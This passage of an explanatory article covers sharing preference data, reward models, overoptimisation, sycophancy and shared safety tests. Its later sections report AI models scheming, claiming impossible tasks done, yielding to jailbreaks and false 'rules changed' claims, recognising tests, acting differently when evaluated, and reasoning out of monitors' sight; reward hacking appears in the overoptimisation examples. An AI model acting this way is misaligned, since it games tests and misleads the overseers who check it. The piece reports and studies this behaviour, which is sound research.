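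Several differences could explain the conflict. Skywork took its RLHF prompts from the same pool as its preference data, so its reward model was scoring answers to familiar kinds of prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ai2's Llama-based reward models had familiar prompts too. Skywork's reward model was also much better, scoring 84.1 on the benchmark compared with 72.9 for Ai2's best. The tests also differed: Skywork's measured chat, while Ai2's included mathematics and factual knowledge, where a wrong answer can still get a high score from a reward model.

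Neither experiment is large. Ai2 used one policy and three reward models from the other lineage, and Skywork used two policies. Together they show that another developer's reward model can work in RLHF, but that a developer has to try it to know whether it does. For a model of this size, a trial takes about two days on 16 GPUs, the specialised chips that developers use for training.

### Why the source of the answers matters

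A reward model's scores are most reliable for answers like those it was trained on. Best-of-N selects from answers the policy already produces, but RLHF can move the policy towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, making overoptimisation a danger. A reward model from the policy's own lineage will usually have been trained on answers closer to the ones it has to score.

Reward models are also slightly biased towards answers from models in the same family as their starting model. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight models and found that reward models ranked answers from their own family a little higher than other reward models did, whichever preference data they were trained on. A policy from another family might gain reward by imitating the reward model's family without getting any better, but the researchers did not test whether this caused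 their RLHF results.

A reward model is also harder to use when it divides text differently from the policy. Language models process text in short chunks called tokens, and each family has its own tokeniser, the program that produces them. If the policy and the reward model have different tokenisers, the developer has to convert every answer back to text and divide it again. Malik and colleagues avoided this complication by using only reward models with the policy's tokeniser, 17 in all, so differences between tokenisers don't explain the poor results. Skywork's work with Qwen and Llama shows that developers can overcome these differences.

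Which model wrote the answers also matters for preference data. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on improving models in several languages, trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on two kinds of data. The model improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on pairs of its own answers. When trained on pairs written by another model, aya-3B, it never gained more than 1.7 points, and in many settings it gained nothing or got slightly worse. Poor data probably doesn't explain the difference, because aya-3B's answers worked well for training aya-3B itself.

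This is compatible with the finding by Djuhera and colleagues that TuluDPO was the best dataset for eight different models. They compared public datasets only with one another, so TuluDPO could still be worse than data made from each model's own answers.

*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) gives a plausible reason. A preference pair teaches a model to avoid the rejected answer, but if another model wrote that answer, the training may go toward correcting mistakes the learner would never make. The chosen answer can also be a problem if the learner was very unlikely to produce anything like it. The paper suggests first training the model to imitate some of the good answers, so that they are no longer so unlikely when preference training begins. It also finds that the answers to which a stronger model assigns the highest probability tend to be likely for smaller models of every family tested,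 so members of a pool could use those probabilities to select data that suits their models.

### How preference data ages

A developer's own preference data comes to resemble borrowed data as its model improves. The model's old answers become less typical of it, and comparisons between them increasingly concern mistakes it no longer makes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that comparisons of a model's current answers can reveal errors of judgement that a fixed dataset hides. Collecting data in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2, keeps the comparisons current.

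A reward model can also become outdated within a single training run, as the policy's answers move away from those the reward model learned from. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes this problem and proposes a small add-on that lets the reward model use the policy's internal signals as well as the text of its answers. The reward model and the policy can come from different families, so in principle a pool could distribute one reward model and each member could train its own add-on. But the reward model would then need access to the policy's internal signals, so a member could no longer get scores just by sending answers to a remote service.

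The age of a public dataset deserves more attention than its size, though old data still has some value. In Skywork's comparison of 39 datasets, a version of Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data came last, with an average score of 44.8. Age only partly explains this result, because the data also covers a single narrow subject. Still, a pool of comparisons would lose value every year if nobody added to it after the first collection.

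### What a reward model keeps from its starting model

A developer that uses another developer's reward model also takes on some of the biases of the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built from Llama or Gemma. Each reward model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". In one case, where the same developer had trained both kinds on the same preference data, the highest-scoring word was "Love" for the Gemma version and "Freedom" for the Llama version.

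The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and the difference was surprisingly durable. One-word answers are an artificial test, and a preference for "Freedom" may never affect how a model scores answers to a programming question. But a company that chose a reward model for its accuracy would probably not know it was also choosing between such values.

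On ordinary prompts, the preference data seems to matter more than the base model. *PoEM* (2026) examines how well other reward models' scores explain those of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. Five smaller Skywork reward models, built from both Llama and Qwen but trained on the same data, together explained 87% of the variation in its scores for different answers to the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups explained 55%. The shared data may not account for the whole difference, because the smaller Skywork models also came from the same team and were better than most of the others. Even so, the result suggests that developers who train on the same cleaned data will get broadly similar reward models, whichever base model they start from.

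### Reward models that reason before scoring

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. The best recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that these work better than other reward models for a developer who did not make them, but it isn't conclusive because all its models came from one family. They might work better because a reasoned assessment of an answer should depend less on which model wrote it.

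Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to judge creative writing, some with reasoning and some giving only a verdict. They evaluated these judges using a larger Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes for stories. The reasoning judges agreed with the larger model more often on pairs of human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train policies, the larger model rated the policy from the verdict-only judge higher in seven of eight settings. In a separate test, a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

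The referee was also a verdict-only model, so it may have favoured stories from the verdict-only side. A second AI judge preferred those stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. Highly rated policies could also have obvious faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of a policy began with the same line. The results support the conclusion that accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how well a reward model will train a policy, even when both come from the same family. They don't establish that reasoning makes reward models worse.

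A more encouraging result for small developers is that the best verdict-only judge for a policy of 4 billion parameters was the largest one tested, with 14 billion. A pool could offer its members judges larger than they could afford to train themselves.

### Which materials carry over best

Prompts probably transfer best between developers. They don't depend on any model's style, and a developer can collect on-policy data by having its own model answer them. They go out of date slowly, although they need updating as people find new uses for AI. Sharing prompts would also make shared reward models more useful, since reward models worked better in RLHF when the prompts were similar to those they were trained on.

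Guidelines and methods come next. Skywork's annotators added eight times as much with the full protocol as without it, and the protocol is a document that is easy to copy. It reflects somebody's view of what a good answer is, so a developer would want to read and change it before using it. Cleaned labels are also valuable across model families, but they become less useful as models improve, and a developer that can afford fresh comparisons of its own model's answers should expect better results from those.

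Finished reward models are good for best-of-N and for checking other people's labels, as Djuhera and colleagues did. For RLHF, Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the recipe for the best reward model rather than the model itself. Ai2 trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model in 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data, about a twelfth of what one RLHF run required. A developer with good shared data and a good recipe can build a reward model to match its own policy, and would therefore save little compute by downloading someone else's.

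## Whether a common pool would make models safer

A pool would help with the parts of safety that people can judge by comparing two answers, such as when a model should refuse or admit ignorance. It would do much less about errors that annotators overlook or reward, since more judgements from people with the same blind spots would not correct those errors. Preference data also matters less to training now than when researchers first proposed sharing it.

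### How much training still relies on human preferences

All of the reinforcement learning OpenAI used to train InstructGPT relied on human comparisons. Developers now have other sources of reward. If a program can check an answer, as it can for many mathematics and coding tasks, they reward correct results directly. For other tasks, an AI model can judge answers using written principles or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Azar (2026) reported that Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank answers.

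Outsiders can only estimate how much human preference data developers still use. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation from June 2026, Lambert said developers probably still use some, but guessed that synthetic data now plays a much bigger part. Reward models are also still in use, but Lambert no longer considers them the main target of reinforcement learning.

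The Chinese company DeepSeek says it needed only a small but varied set of human annotations to train its model on tasks that no program can check. For these tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the usual reward model with rubrics and a reward model that reasons before scoring. The model being trained also serves as this reward model, and DeepSeek trains its judging and answering together.

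NVIDIA has kept RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that starts with automatically checked tasks, moves on to software engineering and ends with RLHF, which improves how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. Finbarr Timbers, who was leaving Ai2 at the time, told Interconnects that NVIDIA saw very large gains from the RLHF stage. He suspected that other developers had dropped RLHF partly because it had gone out of fashion. For a later model, NVIDIA collected new preference data and used RLHF to train an "alignment teacher", a separate model that specialises in good conversation (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026).

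Newer methods can also depend on human preferences indirectly. The AI judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained on HelpSteer3, on part of Arena's 2025 release, and on some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same mixture. Even rubrics can come from preference data. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, an AI model writes five possible rubrics for each preference pair. A check then revises or discards any rubric that does not select the preferred answer.

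A modest, carefully checked pool is more useful than a huge one, because developers increasingly need human judgements to train and test their AI judges. The annotators' reasons may also be worth sharing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on HelpSteer3 and found that 20–30% of the judges' correct choices came with a flawed explanation, such as a trivial complaint that missed the real problem with the worse answer. With only two answers to choose from, a judge can easily be right by luck. When the researchers rewarded judges for making the same main points as human annotators, the judges' choices became more accurate. Few public datasets contain written reasons, so a pool could add them.

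### What people can judge

According to Lambert, developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, for example when deciding which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. Some safety questions are like this. People can reasonably compare two ways of refusing a dangerous request or of telling a user that their medical theory is wrong.

Combining data can help with safety, as it did when Malik and colleagues added Skywork's data to Ai2's. But they measured this on a benchmark for reward models, so the result does not show how much safer a finished chatbot would be.

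Comparisons are less useful when annotators can't tell which answer is better. In early work at OpenAI, a simulated robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A language model can similarly produce a persuasive argument with a subtle error, and adding annotators who would miss the error does not help. Annotators with more expertise, more time or better tools might help, and a pool could pay for them.

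### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation can occur even when annotators judge well, because a reward model only approximates their judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators, who would have cost too much. They trained and tested smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this large model. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and scored the results with the large model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

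Two simple formulas fitted the results. Let *d* be the square root of the distance between the optimised policy and the model it started from. The gain in true quality, as the large reward model measured it, was

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − γd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − γ ln d)

Here α determines how steeply quality rises with distance at first, and γ determines how much the reward model's errors reduce quality later. The values differ between the two methods.

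With best-of-N, the distance is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and γ is 0.4. The gain peaks at 0.625 when *d* is 1.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 12 answers. With about 1,400 answers, *d* is 2.5 and the gain is back to zero, even though the developer has used far more computing. If a better reward model halved γ to 0.2, those 1,400 answers would give a gain of 1.25, twice the earlier peak.

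More preference data made overoptimisation less severe in these experiments. This is a good argument for pooling, particularly for developers with little data, since reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. However, all the labels came from one perfectly consistent judge. Public data contains the judgements of many people and AI models working under different instructions, which may be why Skywork's researchers gained nothing from adding 12 million unchecked pairs.

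A fixed pool would also lack the benefit of fresh data. Gao and colleagues calculate that, in reinforcement learning, a developer who covers the same distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, gains an extra γ*d* ln *k*. Four rounds would add about 1.4γ*d*. The calculation assumes that α and γ stay the same from round to round, but it is consistent with the practice of collecting comparisons throughout training. Each developer would still need to collect some of its own comparisons as it trains.

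Developers who use DPO instead of reinforcement learning still face overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

The 2022 results have limits that matter more now. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could. The experiments also treated the large reward model's judgements as the truth, so the formulas don't cover the further gap between what human annotators choose and what they want.

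### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the best-studied example of that second gap. Sharma and colleagues found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) takes this as a sign that human judgements are part of the cause of sycophancy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias in the data can become a larger one in the model. Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. When training pressure is weak, that share changes by approximately

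(1/β) × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time, β is 1, and the reward model scores agreement 0.4 higher on average. The share of sycophantic answers then rises by about 10 percentage points. If the model had agreed only 2% of the time, the rise would be less than one point. A model that is confident of the facts is therefore much harder to push into sycophancy.

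The researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and tested public reward models on them. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the sycophantic answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

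This is a serious problem for the claim that more preference data would make models safer. The theory assumes a reward model with unlimited data, so too few comparisons cannot explain the bias it describes. Reward models trained on a pool ten times the size would learn the same preference for agreement, perhaps more reliably.

A pool could still collect different data. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief will favour answers that agree with it. They have not tested this, but the concern is plausible for several of the largest public datasets. Visitors to Arena and the French government's site vote on answers to their own questions, and Anthropic's workers judged replies in their own conversations. Having someone else judge would be easy for single questions. It is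 harder for long conversations, as Lambert points out, because someone must choose a reply before the user can continue.

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. This remedy requires a reliable way to detect agreement, including implicit agreement, and a policy may learn to evade the detector. Building and testing such a detector would be a good joint project and would probably reduce sycophancy more than adding another million ordinary comparisons.

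### Shortcuts

Reward models can also learn to rely on features that tend to accompany good answers. If annotators usually choose thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length instead. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) found that a standard reward model's scores were strongly correlated with length, and also correlated with tone and sycophancy.

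They trained a new reward model on a mixture of eight popular public datasets, with an extra penalty when its scores correlated with features such as length or flattery. The correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell almost to zero. The model scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for a reward model of the same size from RLHFlow, the project that assembled the mixture. But on the hardest questions of RM-Bench, a test in which style can mislead, it chose correctly only 46.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The method can also only penalise shortcuts that the developer already knows about.

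Carefully checked data seems to work better. Ye and colleagues' model, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, averaged 71.0 on RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues report an average of 81.1 for a Llama-based reward model with only 3 billion parameters, trained on Skywork's cleaned data. The two projects differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that cleaning a common dataset can reduce the influence of style. The case for pooling is stronger here than it is for sycophancy, because annotators who take the time to check an answer can see that a longer one is no better.

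### Safer models or better products

One objection to pooling is that preference data mostly makes products better, so sharing it would speed up capabilities as much as safety. The evidence for this is fairly strong. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's answers better formatted, more helpful and more useful day to day. Lambert told Interconnects listeners that training on preferences also improves models at mathematics and coding. Malik and colleagues likewise found gains from RLHF on tests that included mathematics and factual knowledge.

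A general pool of helpful answers would probably speed up both alignment and capabilities. A developer who was behind could use it to make a more competitive product with no particular benefit to safety. The 2023 LessWrong post that called for open reward models assumed that sharing them would help alignment without helping capabilities much, which now looks too optimistic.

The best reply is that a pool would add little to what the most capable models can do. Their developers already have large amounts of preference data, and much of the progress in reasoning now comes from training on automatically checked tasks. Developers who are further behind would get most of the gain in capabilities, and much of that gain would be in making their models more pleasant and easier to use.

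A pool could also concentrate on data that does more for safety, such as comparisons of refusals, of honest and dishonest admissions of uncertainty, and of answers to mistaken users. This data would probably improve general ability less than comparisons of essays or code, and some of it might make a product less popular at first. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI has blamed a lapse in its models' behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term signs of user approval. Training a model to disagree with people can reduce that approval, so companies may not produce the data out of commercial interest alone.

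The two kinds of data overlap. A model that corrects its users' mistakes, for example, is also a better tutor and programming assistant. But the objection is much weaker against a pool with a narrow purpose than against one that collects whatever data its members have.

### When many models share a flaw

If many developers train on the same data, an error in it can appear in all their models. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of building a certain flaw into their reward models. If they work separately and their mistakes are independent, on average one of them will have the flaw, and the chance that all ten have it is one in ten billion. If they all rely on a pool that has a 10% chance of introducing the flaw, the average number of flawed models is still one, but there is a one in ten chance that every model has the flaw.

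People and companies use one model to check another, but these checks are much less useful if all the models learned the same mistake from a common pool. A user who doubts an answer can ask a different chatbot. Skywork's researchers combined the judgements of several AI models to keep any single model's bias from determining a label.

Developers have already converged a good deal without a formal pool. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. The base model was an earlier reward model from Skywork, which also produced the study. The researchers took this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024. Raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve results on newer tests. The count covers open reward models on one leaderboard,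 so it is weak evidence about the models behind commercial chatbots, but it shows that developers quickly adopt free models and data that score well.

Christian and colleagues' work on inherited values suggests that starting from different base models would preserve some variety. It would probably not preserve enough, given how similarly Skywork's Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models scored ordinary answers.

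However, keeping data private gives less protection than the ten-developer example implies. Developers' mistakes are not independent when they all hire people who like being agreed with. Shapira and colleagues found similar rates of sycophancy in public reward models of quite different designs. Some of those models may have shared training data, so the result does not show how much of the bias came from human nature. Still, collecting data separately would be unlikely to remove the bias.

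Openness also makes flaws easier to find. Researchers found the backwards labels in public preference data, the value biases in leading reward models and those models' tendency to score sycophantic answers highly because they could download the data and models. In the example above, if inspection halved the chance of a flaw, it would also halve the average number of affected models, but there would still be a one in twenty chance that all ten had the flaw.

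However, finding a flaw does not fix it. Anthropic's 2022 data remains popular despite its poor results in recent comparisons. A pool would need someone to publish corrections and record which models had used which version, so that developers knew when to retrain. Otherwise, inspection could reveal more and more problems in models that people continue to use.

For ordinary errors such as wrong labels, the benefit of many inspectors probably outweighs the risk of a shared flaw, because such errors are easy to recognise once somebody looks. The case for pooling is weaker for biases that the inspectors share and for deliberately poisoned data. Members could limit the damage by adding their own comparisons and training their own reward models, so that they do not rely on the pool alone.

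### Whose preferences to include

People disagree about what makes a good answer, and a pool used by many developers would spread its annotators' views further than any one company's data does. Two public datasets show how much the choice of annotators matters.

In 2024, Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models across 8,011 conversations. The researchers encouraged participants to discuss values and controversial subjects, and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They also recruited samples that matched the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Different groups chose different topics, and the ranking of the models depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. A developer who used only one group's ratings could therefore choose a model that other groups liked less.

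Meta's Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, covers fewer countries but has far more comparisons. Meta's researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that people's preferences varied considerably more than the answers of 21 leading models. This limits ordinary preference data, because annotators can't choose a kind of answer that no model gives. If all the answers to a question about family life put personal independence first, researchers can't learn from annotators' choices how many people would put duty to their parents first.

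To solve this, the researchers prompted a model to give answers that reflected different values, which made it easier for alignment methods to learn what different groups wanted. They then used this approach to collect almost 200,000 comparisons in the same five countries. Their finding that the leading models tend to answer alike also means that pooling answers from many developers' models would not automatically produce enough variety.

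A pool of varied judgements needs a method for combining them. Interconnects' *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment* argues that AI researchers should learn from social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. The theory applies to choices that developers often treat as technical details, such as who judges which answers, whether they give scores or rankings, and how many people judge each pair.

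The standard method averages out disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a certain question and 40% prefer a gentle one. The Bradley-Terry formula scores the blunt answer about 0.4 higher, which correctly represents a fairly even split. But best-of-N always picks the answer with the highest score. If a model produces each kind of answer half the time, the best of four will be blunt 94% of the time, so the 40% who prefer a gentle answer will rarely get one.

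Averaging can also hide what majorities prefer. If three equal groups rank answers A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent all three majorities, so a Bradley-Terry reward model would give the answers the same score, as if people had no preference.

Interconnects suggests giving the reward model some characteristics of each annotator, so that it can predict how different people would judge an answer. Developers could then consider a whole population's views, or let users describe themselves and get answers that suit them. The post also discusses a proposal for "pluralistic" models, which could present several reasonable views in one answer or adopt a particular perspective when asked.

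The most practical lesson for a pool is to publish each person's judgement separately, because a developer can average the votes later but can't recover them from an average. This conflicts with how NVIDIA and Skywork cleaned their data, since both favoured comparisons on which people agreed. Favouring agreement makes sense for coding questions, where disagreement often means somebody made a mistake, but for questions about religion or politics the disagreement may be the most useful part of the data.

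Keeping it would cost more, since a pool would need several judgements of each pair from people with different backgrounds. A majority of annotators may also prefer an answer that flatters them or is unfair to a minority. Counting their votes more carefully does not make that answer safer, so developers would still need written standards for such cases.

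## Sharing tests as well as training data

Developers that disagree about whose preferences to train on can still run the same tests and compare the results. In several ways, tests are easier to share than training data. But once a test is public, its questions get into training data and developers start working towards a high score, so the score gradually stops measuring what it used to.

### Why tests are easier to share

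Testing a model requires only its answers, not its training data, so tests avoid the lineage problem that makes borrowed reward models unreliable in RLHF. In a project Anthropic describes, researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did models from the same company. The scenarios also exposed contradictions in a written specification of how models should behave.

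Two developers' safety results may not be comparable without a common test, because each company writes its own prompts, decides for itself what counts as a failure and tends to look for the failures it already knows about.

Sharing a test also reveals less about how a developer trains its models. Preference data usually contains answers from the company's own models and reflects its private instructions to annotators. A test of whether a model admits ignorance shows that the company cares about honesty, but not how it trained for it. The difference between tests and training data is only one of degree, though, because others who can run a test themselves can usually train on it too. A question with one right answer and three wrong ones can be turned into three preference pairs, and an automatic grader can serve as a reward in training.

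### How a test wears out

Contamination, meaning test material in the training data, can happen by accident because developers collect text from across the web, where people post test questions. Suppose a model could answer 70% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score about 76% and rank above a model that can answer 75% and has memorised none.

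A developer can also overfit to a test without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. There can be many versions, as Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for their experiments. Suppose a developer trains 100 equally good versions whose scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The developer will want to publish the version with the best score, but that score will be about 2.5 points above the version's true level on average.

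### RewardBench and its replacement

RewardBench, the standard test for reward models, shows how this happens. Ai2 released the first version in March 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, and called it the first benchmark and leaderboard of its kind. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. *RewardBench*, the paper that introduced the test, describes the differences between the answers as subtle but verifiable, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. The items came from existing tests of language models, which developers may already have trained on or tuned for. The best scores are now close to the maximum, with a Skywork reward model listed at 97.8% on Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a page that collects benchmark results.

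RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that real people asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues started with around 3,000 prompts, made sure none overlapped with twenty widely used tests, and removed more than a third after further checks.

To produce wrong answers for the factuality test, the researchers told models to insert small errors, then kept an answer only if two AI judges agreed on whether it was accurate. For the focus test, they had a model alter the question slightly and used answers to the altered version as the wrong answers. For a prompt about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the wrong answers discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion.

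| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should score highest | Best overall model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer with no factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The answer that refuses or complies when it should | 96.7 |
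| Focus | 495 | The answer to the question the user asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Every right answer above every wrong one, with little preference between the right ones | 81.2 |

Models score about 20 points lower on version 2 than on version 1. Much of that drop could come from version 2 using three wrong answers per question instead of one. A reward model that scores the right answer above any one wrong answer 90% of the time would score it above all three 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent, so the extra answers could lower its score by up to 17 points.

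The relationship between the two sets of scores is better evidence of overfitting. Among reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, those that scored higher on version 1 also tended to score higher on version 2. This relationship was weaker among other groups' models, which the researchers take as a sign that developers may have been tuning for version 1. Outside models also differ more in design, which could also explain the weaker relationship. But Skywork found that higher version 1 scores did not reliably carry over to newer tests, so overfitting probably explains at least part of the difference.

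The scores in the table belong to Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model, which averaged 84.1, the highest in the paper. The paper's AI judges date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Wizwand lists a best score of 92.1 without naming the model, but its list is incomplete, because its top score for precise instructions is lower than the paper's. Stanford's AIMS Lab, whose database covers 188 models, does not count the benchmark as saturated. Version 2 probably still separates good reward models from weaker ones, though the best models have less room for improvement than when it came out.

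Version 2 will probably become less useful as a test, as version 1 did. Its prompts were unseen before Ai2 published them, but any developer can now download them with the correct answers marked.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Developers can also share tests by running them on each other's models, without publishing them first. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

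OpenAI's tests covered four areas.

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them.
- **Jailbreaks**, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its safeguards. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, however, the gap with o3 closed once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.
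- **False statements.** The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones.
- **Scheming**, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor or claiming to have finished an impossible task. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each, and o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall.

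Anthropic's tests of the OpenAI models covered misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

The most useful results showed how models failed. In one test, models acted as a mathematics tutor told not to give away full solutions. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a message that mentioned a programme director, but often gave in when the user claimed that the rules had changed. OpenAI's o3 did the opposite. A calm message from a user who claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the teaching worked on all but one of the models. A company that tested only its own models would be less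 likely to notice that such weaknesses differ between developers.

OpenAI warned against treating the results as a ranking. People had found many of the hostile prompts by probing particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI had built almost all the scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models. Its models also accept an extra layer of developer instructions that Claude lacks. o3 passed over 98% of the tutoring-style conflicts with that layer, but OpenAI left the layer out to keep the comparison fair. Like preference data, a test also reflects its author's view of a good answer. The test of false statements, for example, depended on a judgment about how many refusals are worth one fewer error.

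The exercise needed little access. OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, through which customers send prompts to its models, and both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that sit outside the models. Neither company had to share model files or training data.

The arrangement depended on goodwill. According to a news report republished by MEXC, Anthropic soon afterwards cut off another OpenAI team's access for breaking Anthropic's ban on using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. Even so, a company can withdraw this kind of access whenever it likes, so a permanent arrangement would need firmer terms.

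The effect on the models is hard to judge. OpenAI valued Anthropic's more unusual tests, such as those on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, but said that most of the problems Anthropic found matched its existing priorities. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5, with improvements in several of these areas, before the results came out.

### Shared tools

OpenAI's main practical request after the exercise was for common software and standards to make future rounds easier to run. The same questions can produce different scores if testers grade the answers differently or if only some of them let the model search the web.

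Much test sharing relies on Inspect, a free toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them and a scoring method, and Inspect can run the resulting test on models from many developers. In June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its own evaluations. It has also agreed to share evaluation practices and findings with its Australian counterpart.

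Tools are the easiest part of testing to share because publishing them does not give away the questions. Developers can run private tests with public software and still know that they are measuring things in the same way. However, if everyone uses the same format, models may detect tests more easily.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

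In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Testers cannot rely on such remarks, because newer models can do more thinking without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous limit of about six minutes.

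Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal signals during automated audits to see whether the model acted on the possibility that it was being tested, rather than just considering it. In 43% of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic does not say whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, it's hard to know how far to discount a good score.

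Two recent experiments suggest that a model's behavior in a test depends heavily on its guess about the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one changed the rate in the opposite direction.

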